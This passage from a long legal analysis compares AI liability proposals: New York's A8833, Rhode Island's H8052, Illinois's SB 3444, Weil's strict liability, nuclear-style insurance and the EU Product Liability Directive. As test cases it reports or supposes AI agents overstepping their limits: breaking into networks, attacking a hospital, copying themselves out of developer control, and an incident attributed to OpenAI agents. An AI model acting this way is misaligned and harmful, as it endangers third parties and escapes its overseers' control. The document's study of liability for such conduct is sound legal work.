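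*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective approach, in which courts would weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. The proposal draws on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. A court could then treat an agent that spent three days breaking into a network differently from a chatbot that gave one bad answer, without making the AI a legal person. This approach would fit the facts better than a single presumption, but victims would find it harder to predict whether they could win.

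### Two defences for the developer

A developer would not be strictly liable if it proved that its model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. If a model that reads X-rays misses a tumour that a competent radiologist could also have missed, the patient would have no claim under the bill.

The other defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model does the job less well than its user expected, but a person who did the same would not have committed a tort or crime. For example, a chemical plant might use a model to detect leaks early. If the model missed a pattern that no human engineer would have noticed, and the leak injured people nearby, the developer could use this defence.

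Both defences mostly repeat what the claimant has to prove anyway. If a radiologist would not have been negligent, the model's conduct doesn't count as negligent either, and the claim fails without any defence. A defence might matter if an AI security agent shuts down a stranger's infected server to stop an attack. A person who did that without permission might commit a tort, but the developer could try to show that careful human specialists would have done the same.

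TechNet objects that nobody has established a human standard of care for everything a general-purpose model can do. For instance, no person does the job of an agent that monitors 10,000 servers at once. This is a real difficulty, and the developer would bear most of the risk because it has to prove the defence.

Under the New York bill, a successful defence protects the developer only from strict liability. The patient with the missed tumour could still sue for ordinary negligence, perhaps by showing that the developer had ignored a cheap way to make the model better than a radiologist.

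### Rhode Island's version

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson proposed a similar law in Rhode Island in 2025. Gu said it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", which occur when a system does something harmful that its user never intended (What's Up Newp, 2025). Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version, H8052, in February 2026 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026).

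| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Any AI system |
| Who counts as a developer | Whoever first trained the model | Also anyone who fine-tunes a model |
| Who can claim | Only non-users | Anyone injured |
| When a user or intermediary's conduct defeats the claim | They intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended it, or it resulted from their negligence |
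| What a successful defence defeats | Strict liability only | All liability, including ordinary negligence |
| Status | In committee until the session ends | Failed in 2026 |

Rhode Island's rule about users is better than New York's. A school might use an AI agent with sensible precautions, knowing that any agent can misbehave. Under New York's bill, the school's knowledge could defeat an injured person's claim, but under Rhode Island's, the developer would remain liable unless the school had been careless.

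H8052's defences are much harsher on victims. The previous year's bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), made the human standard of care a defence to strict liability, as in New York. H8052 turned both defences into an "absolute defense", which also bars claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a model drives lorries in fog about as well as a careful person, and its developer neglects to install a free update that would make it much better. If a lorry hits a cyclist whom a careful human driver would also have hit, the cyclist could argue today that the developer was negligent. H8052 would remove that claim, leaving him worse off than if there were no new law. The defences also refer to a "covered model", which the bill never defines, so a court would first have to decide which systems they protect.

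In March, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the AI bills that failed in that year's session.

### The hospital attack under A8833

Suppose that in version A of the test case, a freight company asked the model to rearrange its deliveries, and the model attacked the hospital's network while doing so. The families and the hospital would have a strong claim against the developer. A person who did this would have committed several crimes and torts, and the presumption would satisfy the requirement of intent. The freight company neither wanted nor expected the attack. The jury would not have to consider how well the developer had tested its model.

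The bill would also make legal cause simpler to prove. In a negligence case, the families must connect the deaths to the developer's carelessness, and the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, an argument that California's AB 316 leaves open. Under A8833, the families would only have to connect the deaths to the model's conduct, and deaths are an obvious consequence of disabling a hospital's computers. Compensation might be modest, since New York generally limits relatives' recovery for a death to their financial losses, and the bill does not clearly change that.

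The developer's best argument might concern the word "non-user", which the bill does not define. If the hospital's billing department uses the same model, or one of the relatives uses it to plan meals, a literal reading would mean that they are not non-users. A court would probably reject this reading because it would exclude much of the public. The more sensible reading is that the user is whoever gave the model the task.

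When a model misbehaves in its developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face attack, the developer is arguably the only user, so it would escape strict liability if it could reasonably have anticipated the attack. The warnings that OpenAI received in May and June would therefore help it avoid strict liability. A court could prevent this by holding that a developer cannot be its own user. A victim could also claim both negligence and strict liability, because a developer that should have expected the attack was probably negligent, and one that could not have expected it would be strictly liable.

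In version B, the claim under the bill probably fails because the criminal group uses the model, in the ordinary sense of "use", and intends the attack. If the group also retrains the model to stop refusing requests, the developer could call the group an intermediary that "fine-tuned" the model, although "intermediary" normally describes a business between the developer and its customers.

The families could argue that "user" means somebody with permission to use the model. Then no user or intermediary intended the attack, and the developer would be strictly liable for a thief's crime, even if its security could have stopped all but the most capable foreign intelligence services. Legislators who wanted such a severe result would probably have mentioned theft. Gu's description of the Rhode Island bill, which has the same structure, also suggests that the bill is meant for accidents, not deliberate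 crimes. The families would therefore have to rely on negligence, and the result would depend heavily on how their state treats crimes by third parties.

Theft would not always protect the developer from liability. If the gang used the stolen model to write fake restaurant reviews and the model attacked a hospital without being asked, the gang would not have intended the attack and might have had no reason to expect it. If a model copied itself out of the developer's control and attacked the hospital, it would have no user. The developer could be strictly liable in both cases.

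### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wanted SB 1047 to make developers pay without proof of a specific failure, has defended strict liability at length. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting rock and keeping a pet tiger, which are both subject to strict liability because they are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully.

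*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's theory, describes two ways to extend strict liability to AI. Judges could decide that it applies to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, or state legislatures could require courts to apply it to certain AI harms. A8833 would extend strict liability by statute, so judges would not have to add AI to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities.

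The tiger comparison works well for unpredictability. An owner can raise a tiger from birth and still not know what it will do, and a developer is in much the same position with its model. The comparison works less well for the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people use AI models. Weil's supporters can answer that very few companies train frontier models, and that blasting is also uncommon even though many people live in buildings whose foundations required it.

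The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's underlying aim as making AI companies bear the risks they create for other people. Negligence does this only partly, because a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has little financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Under strict liability, it would owe damages for those accidents and would count them as an operating cost.

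Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. He also endorsed Rhode Island's 2025 bill, saying in a General Assembly press release that developers of powerful but poorly controlled systems were taking risks with innocent people and that current laws did not always hold them accountable.

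Others would limit strict liability to disasters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill in July that would apply the rule for ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful systems if they cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. A8833 sets no minimum level of harm, so a single injured tenant could sue under it.

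The institute also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can hardly test or repair the model. A8833 would not ban such contracts, as SB 1047 would have. So if their contract allowed it, a developer could pay the victims and then demand the money back from the freight company.

### Effects on innovation and open models

TechNet argues that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety, because careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. This is mostly wrong, because careful developers should have fewer accidents. If a $5 million test prevents an average of $20 million in claims, a developer has a good reason to run it.

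Ramakrishnan makes a more serious argument. He prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion of benefits, of which the developer would earn $2 billion, and would cause an average of $3 billion of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not have to pay for the harm, so it would release the model.

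This argument is strong if the benefits are large and the developer cannot charge for them, as with a medical discovery that anyone can copy. It is weaker if customers receive most of the benefits, because the developer can then raise its prices. A negligence rule also makes injured people bear losses so that everyone else can benefit. A8833 reduces this conflict somewhat, because a developer would pay only for harm from conduct that would be wrongful if a person did it.

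TechNet warns that Rhode Island's bill would expose developers that publish their model weights to liability for how other people modify and use the models. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) adds that the original developer can see little or nothing of how others use its model, and that many products combine several models from different teams. However, the New York and Rhode Island bills would make such a developer strictly liable only when the model misbehaves in a way the user didn't intend, not when a user deliberately commits a crime with it.

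The objection is much stronger against Rhode Island's H8052 than against New York's A8833. H8052 has no size threshold and treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so a student who adapted a small model and published it could be strictly liable for what the model did on a stranger's computer. A8833 would affect only organisations that can spend more than $100 million training one model.

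### Would developers look for fewer risks?

Ramakrishnan's main criticism applies to tort liability in general. He expects it to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these dangers, so he calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

A developer that tests how its model behaves around hospital equipment may get a bad result. Under negligence, that result would become the claimants' best evidence if the company released the model anyway. Under strict liability, the claimants would not need it, because the company would have to pay for an attack whether or not it had run the test. The company would therefore benefit from finding the problem early, so strict liability should discourage this kind of research less than negligence does.

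The bill would not entirely remove developers' incentive for secrecy. Victims would still have to prove that a particular developer's model caused the harm, and a published account of how the model behaves could help them do so. A8833 would also give developers a reason to publish warnings, since a user who had read one might have been able to anticipate the model's conduct. But this would reward developers more for listing many possible dangers than for carefully researching any one of them.

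Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or credible and neutral experts, must have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly before anything goes wrong. Legislators could combine this power with either kind of liability. An inspector could then require the test on hospital equipment even if the company didn't want to run it.

### Damage beyond what a company can pay

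Strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it could pay. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that its model will cause $100 billion of harm. That harm averages $100 million a year, but the company can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its own average loss is only $2 million a year. If a precaution against the accident cost $15 million a year, the company would save money by skipping it, even though the precaution would save the public far more.

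In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes, up to human extinction, for which nobody could pay compensation. He proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for part of that risk earlier, when a smaller accident comes to court.

Suppose that a model, at release, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an average loss of $100 million. Suppose it also had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident that revealed the same danger, such as the hospital attack. If a court added $5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would face an average cost of $100 million at release, equal to the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

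Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. They might apply if a model attacked a hospital because it ignored limits on its authority, since the same flaw could cause something much worse. They probably would not apply if a model misread a stop sign. Weil acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer might train its model to leave hospitals alone without training it to stop breaking into networks.

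A8833 contains nothing like this proposal, and courts might not accept it. American juries normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's version would also have to apply to careful developers. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages more than nine times the compensation. In the hospital case, a $5 billion award would be about seven times the property damage. If the smaller accident had caused only $10 million in harm, the same award would be 500 times the compensation.

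The amount would also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. The best evidence of them would often be the developer's own research, and plaintiffs could use a company's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to calculate the damages. Large punitive damages could therefore bring back the problem that Ramakrishnan describes.

Insurance is the more conventional part of Weil's plan. In a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he combined strict liability and punitive damages with a duty to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. If the $2 billion company had to insure itself for $20 billion, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year for the risk of the larger accident. If the insurer could check the company's precautions, it could lower the premium after the company spent $15 million on removing the risk, which would make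 the spending worthwhile. Victims could also collect more, although most of a $100 billion loss would remain unpaid.

TechNet says the Rhode Island bill would create liability that is difficult to insure. Insurers have few past serious AI accidents on which to base prices, and the same flaw could affect many developers at once. Nuclear power offers a precedent for a partial solution. The operator of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of insurance, and all the operators share the cost of a worse accident up to roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, so the public still bears some of the risk.

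A8833 requires no insurance, so the families and the hospital in the test case could win easily and still go largely unpaid. If the developer had spent most of its investors' money on training the model and had only $140 million left, it could pay at most a fifth of the hospital's property damage.

### The draft CLAIM Act

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026, separately from her FRONTIER Act on incident reporting. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, says the draft is meant to help injured people win damages from developers.

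A legislature could make these suits easier without adopting strict liability. It could declare that developers owe a duty of care to strangers, which would help in states where judges have been reluctant to recognise one. It could also presume that a developer was careless whenever its model did something that would be a tort or crime if a person did it, but let the developer prove otherwise. A8833 goes further still, because a developer could not escape liability by proving that it had taken care. The draft is meant to favour victims more than ordinary negligence law does, but it would impose strict liability only if proof of reasonable care no longer protected a developer.

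The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking uses a standard closer to negligence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is easier to prove than the recklessness Hawley outlined in September, because a developer that never thought about the danger could still have had reason to know of it. But in version A, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe the hospital nothing under the Hawley-Murphy bill, compared with up to the full $700 million under A8833.

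## The Illinois bill to shield developers from liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from lawsuits over the largest disasters their models cause. A developer whose carelessness led to hundreds of deaths would have owed nothing if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. Ordinary liability law would still have applied below a certain level of harm. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026. OpenAI supported it in April but rejected its central clause in May, and it stalled in the state Senate.

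### What counted as a critical harm

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill is formally called, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of these ways:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
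- The model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence. Soliciting or helping with such a crime also counts.

The minimum levels of harm apply to both. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself. But under the bill's text, a chemical attack that injured 30 people would qualify only if it also caused $1 billion in damage.

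This definition closely resembles the one in New York's 2025 RAISE Act. Developers benefited from a narrow definition in New York, where they had to guard against critical harms, but from a broad one in Illinois, where they would not have to pay for them. Suppose a model running a chain of clinics prescribes fatal doses to 150 patients. To use the shield, its developer would have to persuade the court that the model's conduct was criminal by human standards, while the families would argue that it was an innocent mistake.

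### What the developer had to publish

The first document, a safety and security protocol, had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harm, what it does about the risks it finds and how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. The second was a transparency report, due when the model was released, with a summary of the test results. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or the security and did not require an outside audit.

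The developer also had to have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. Under a literal reading, a company could promise to monitor its model for signs of an attack, stop a month after release and keep the shield. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

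A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify in either of two other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement letting a US federal agency study and evaluate its models and release information about the evaluations of public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU code in 2025 and had had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. They might therefore have gained the shield by doing little more than they already were.

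These routes were carelessly drafted. A developer that took one of them would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the condition on intentional and reckless conduct. A company could therefore argue that its agreement satisfied that condition too. A court would probably have rejected this argument, since accepting it would protect a developer that caused a disaster on purpose.

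### More deaths, less liability

Suppose the hospital in the test case is in Illinois and the developer has published both documents. In version A, where the model attacks without being asked, the 12 deaths and $700 million of damage are below the bill's minimums, so the families and the hospital could still sue for negligence. If the same attack killed 120 people, the bill would shield a careless developer from having to compensate them.

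| Attack by a model acting on its own | Careless developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 deaths, $700 million of damage | Liable | Liable |
| 12 deaths, $1 billion of damage | Not liable | Liable |
| 99 deaths, $700 million of damage | Liable | Liable |
| 120 deaths, $700 million of damage | Not liable | Liable |

SB 3444 would have barred families' claims once the death toll reached 100, including claims over the first 99 deaths. By contrast, negligence law normally requires more precautions as the possible loss grows.

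The bill would have given some developers a reason to argue that the damage was larger than the plaintiff claimed, when defendants usually argue that it was smaller. A developer facing a $700 million claim would have benefited from showing another $300 million of damage, because the total would then have reached the bill's $1 billion threshold. It might have been able to count damage at other hospitals, since the bill, unlike California's SB 53, did not require all the harm to come from a single incident.

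The outcome in Version B would have depended on how closely the gang supervised the stolen model, as under New York's 2025 act. If its members approved each step, the shield would not apply, and the families of 120 victims could sue the developer for guarding the weights badly. If the gang told the model to attack every hospital in the state and left it running, the shield would probably apply, even though the developer's security was just as bad. If the gang used the model to make a biological weapon that killed 120 people, the shield would apply however closely the gang was involved.

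### What recklessness would have meant

SB 3444 does not define recklessness. Under Illinois criminal law, it requires awareness of the risk and a gross departure from reasonable care. Civil courts in Illinois more often ask whether conduct was "willful and wanton". The state's supreme court said in *Ziarko v. Soo Line Railroad* (1994) that such conduct can be only slightly worse than negligence or close to intentional harm. Developers would have argued for the criminal definition and victims for the looser civil one.

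If OpenAI's agents had killed 120 people in Illinois on the weekend of the Hugging Face attack, the victims' families could argue in a negligence case that OpenAI's repairs were inadequate and that it should have been running its monitors. If the shield applied, neither failure would be enough to prove recklessness, provided OpenAI honestly believed that the repairs had solved the problem and nobody had thought about the monitors. The families would need evidence that someone at OpenAI had recognised the danger and gone ahead anyway.

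They might also have had to show that OpenAI recognised the risk of harm on the scale the bill described, because a developer lost the shield only if it recklessly caused "the critical harms". A developer could admit knowing that its agents might break into a server but deny having considered that they might kill 100 people.

OpenAI may not have been able to use the shield. The bill required developers to publish a transparency report when they released a model, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could have argued that the report was not yet due, and the families could have argued that a developer without a report did not meet the bill's conditions for protection.

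If a model's weights were stolen, the developer's liability would have depended on what it knew about its own security. Suppose the head of security warns the executives in writing that 400 employees can copy the weights and that a gang has tried to bribe two of them. If the executives postpone the fix until after a product launch, a jury could easily call that reckless. But if nobody had ever checked how many employees had access, the company would probably be only negligent, and the shield would protect it. The bill would have given companies a reason not to examine their own security too closely.

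The protocol would have given victims some help, because the company would have lost the shield if it had dropped a promised security rule before releasing the model. The families could then have sued for ordinary negligence.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the bill's failure

OpenAI told Wired in April that it supported approaches like this because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Tolomia reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, also warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill would have partly addressed these concerns by ceasing to apply once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements and by accepting compliance with another state's similar framework.

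A patchwork of state laws is a real problem for a company that has to write a different safety document for each state, but Illinois could have addressed this by accepting other states' documents, without protecting careless developers from lawsuits. A better argument for the shield is that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, so victims would lose less from the shield than it seems. That may be true of a $100 billion loss, but the bill's protection began at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

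Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an overstatement, since the bill would not have shielded developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* adds that developers would have had to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to the state Attorney General.

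Legal experts were mostly scathing about SB 3444. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, told Munis that it required very little of developers in exchange for almost total protection. Anat Lior, the Drexel University law professor, said a company's state of mind is usually irrelevant to its liability when the activity is highly dangerous. Her comparison holds only if frontier AI belongs in the same category as explosives, which courts have not accepted. But the bill would still have required victims to prove much more than they must under ordinary negligence law.

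Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that in mid-May Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". By then the Senate had extended the bill's deadline several times. On 22 May it sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which decides which bills get a hearing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That usually means a bill is dead, although legislators could still revive this one until their term ends in January 2027. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its reporting and audit law, which does not shield developers.

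### How nuclear power limits liability

Congress had faced a similar question in the 1950s. Electricity companies did not want to build nuclear reactors because one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability but made sure money would be available for victims.

Today, if an accident costs more than the operator's compulsory insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, these contributions can reach about $15.8 billion. If an accident caused $7 billion of damage, the insurer would pay the first $500 million and the operators would pay the remaining $6.5 billion, or about $68 million per reactor. The limit on liability matters only if the damage exceeds the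 insurance and maximum contributions combined, roughly $16 billion. In that case, Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

The act can also make claims easier to prove. If the federal regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator cannot argue that it was careful or that an unforeseeable act by someone else caused the accident. A similar rule for AI would help the families in version B, because the developer could not blame the thieves. The regulator has never declared one, however, not even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

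SB 3444 had none of these protections for victims. It required no insurance, created no industry fund, and made claims harder to prove. A nuclear operator and its industry pay for the first $16 billion of an accident, whereas under SB 3444 a careless AI developer would have paid for all the damage if it was below $1 billion and none of it if it reached that amount.

This difference could also matter to a court. The US Supreme Court upheld the nuclear liability limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), pointing out that victims received a reasonable substitute for their ordinary right to sue, including a guaranteed fund. Under SB 3444, families would have lost that right and received only access to a developer's safety documents in return.

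The nuclear model would need changes to work for AI because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If ten companies had to provide the same $15.8 billion, each could owe about $1.6 billion after a competitor's accident. The largest could pay this, but a start-up could not, so legislators might have to base contributions on revenue or computing power. But sharing the cost of accidents would give companies a strong interest in each other's safety.

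### California's SB 813 and a possible federal shield

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, instead has private experts review a developer's safety measures. Earlier drafts gave developers that passed the review a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. It is unconfirmed whether the version signed in September 2026 kept that defence.

If the defence survived, it could matter in the test case even with only 12 deaths, because the drafts did not limit it to catastrophes. The families would face a certificate saying that the developer's precautions were good enough. Without the defence, the developer could still show the certificate to a jury as evidence of reasonable care, and the families could answer that the reviewers had missed something. Either way, an outside review is a better reason to trust a developer than a protocol it wrote for itself, provided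 that the reviewers do not depend on the developer for income.

Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, says in a report carried by the California State Senate's *In The News* that other states could copy McNerney's voluntary review panels. In the same report, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind. A federal shield would matter far more than the Illinois one because it could override every state's negligence law. Some Democrats in Congress are moving the other way. Grande reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks on the same day Trahan released her draft to make lawsuits against developers easier.

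### Contracts that make the customer responsible

A developer can also try to limit its liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If an agent deletes a customer's sales records, such a clause may stop the customer from recovering the loss from the provider.

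The clause does not stop an injured stranger from suing, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a builder and a homeowner agree that the homeowner will be responsible for any falling bricks, a passer-by hit by one can still sue the builder for carelessness. In version A, the families of the dead patients are in the same position. A legislature could take away their claims, as SB 3444 tried to do, but a contract between a developer and its customer cannot.

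An indemnity clause in a contract can still make the customer reimburse the developer. But if the customer were a freight company worth $30 million, it could repay less than a twentieth of the hospital's $700 million, so such a clause protects a developer much better against small claims than against disasters. Courts also read these clauses narrowly when a company uses them to make someone else pay for its own carelessness, and California does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury.

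The customer may be in a worse position than the developer. Strangers can sue the customer too, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. A small business that accepts sole responsibility for an agent could therefore owe money for a flaw that only the developer could have found or fixed.

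Some victims may already have a contract with the developer. If the hospital's billing department uses the same model, the hospital may have agreed to limit its claims to, say, a year's fees. The developer would argue that the limit covers the attack, and the hospital would reply that the attack had nothing to do with its billing software. Disney tried a similar argument in 2024, after a woman died from an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in one of its Florida resorts. It told the court that her husband had to take his claim to private arbitration, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. After public criticism, Disney withdrew the argument before a judge ruled on it. An AI developer could try the same argument against a victim's relative who had used its chatbot for something unrelated, such as planning meals.

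## European product liability from December 2026

A developer that puts a defective AI model on the European market from 9 December 2026 will have to compensate anyone the model injures, even if nobody at the company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets this rule and replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. Member states must write the directive into their own laws, so a victim in Munich would sue under German law and one in Lyon under French law. The directive works well for victims when a released model attacks somebody without being told to, but probably not when the model was stolen.

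### Which models count as products

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's directive includes software in its definition. The adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also contains recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts but do not bind them. According to the recitals, software is a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud, as most users of frontier models do, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. If a software firm builds a booking agent on a developer's model and a defect in the model injures someone, the victim can claim full compensation from either company.

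The new rules cover products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old law, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new one. A minor bug fix would not qualify, but an update that lets a chatbot operate its users' computers could, because it would create a new hazard, if the developer's first risk assessment had not foreseen the change.

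Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new regimes will run side by side for about ten years. The overlap should matter for less time for frontier models, because developers replace them often.

### Claims by people, not companies

Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property and for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property they used only for work or data they used for work at all. Suppose an agent ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer used both for work and privately, and erases her files. She can claim for the laptop and her holiday pictures, but not for her clients' wedding pictures.

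The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so someone tricked out of their savings by a model has no claim under it. Neither does someone whose private data was leaked but not destroyed or corrupted, although European data protection law may help them.

Under the directive, member states may not cap the total that a company owes to people who qualify. Germany previously capped it at €85 million for injuries from the same defect. Member states also could not shield developers from these claims the way Illinois's SB 3444 would have. A developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude the liability. Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

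### A model that surprises its developer

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Defectiveness depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, so a developer can be liable even if it ran every sensible test. Courts must consider whether the product can learn or acquire new features after release. The recitals to the EU directive add that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody programmed its model to act as it did.

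According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer also cannot avoid liability simply by warning of every conceivable side effect. Under New York's A8833, by contrast, a developer could use such warnings to argue that the user should have anticipated the model's misconduct.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. A toaster leaves the manufacturer's hands when it is sold, but a developer that can still update its model remains in control of it. The developer loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from a missing safety update. If it learns in March that its agent sometimes breaks into other networks and has not fixed the problem by June, it cannot rely on how the model behaved at its launch in January.

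A manufacturer's control also includes modifications it authorises, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service might remain liable for a customer's altered version. The developer could reply that it only made modification technically possible. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of other companies' components merely by making it technically possible.

The test is less clear for ordinary mistakes. Nobody expects an agent to attack a hospital, but it is harder to say how many tumours the public should expect a medical model to miss. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. For such mistakes, a judge may compare risks, benefits and possible precautions, much as in a negligence case.

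### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to present evidence, such as 70,000 messages between agents, in an understandable form.

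German courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American courts, which give litigants broad access to each other's documents. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany's new law also extends the duty to disclose to third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. A court could therefore order a cloud provider to produce its logs. An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the results.

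A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company refuses to disclose the evidence the court has ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

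Under the recitals, a court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a victim in one country might rely on proof from an earlier case in another. The developer could answer that the copies ran with different instructions, tools or safeguards.

### Dangers that nobody could detect

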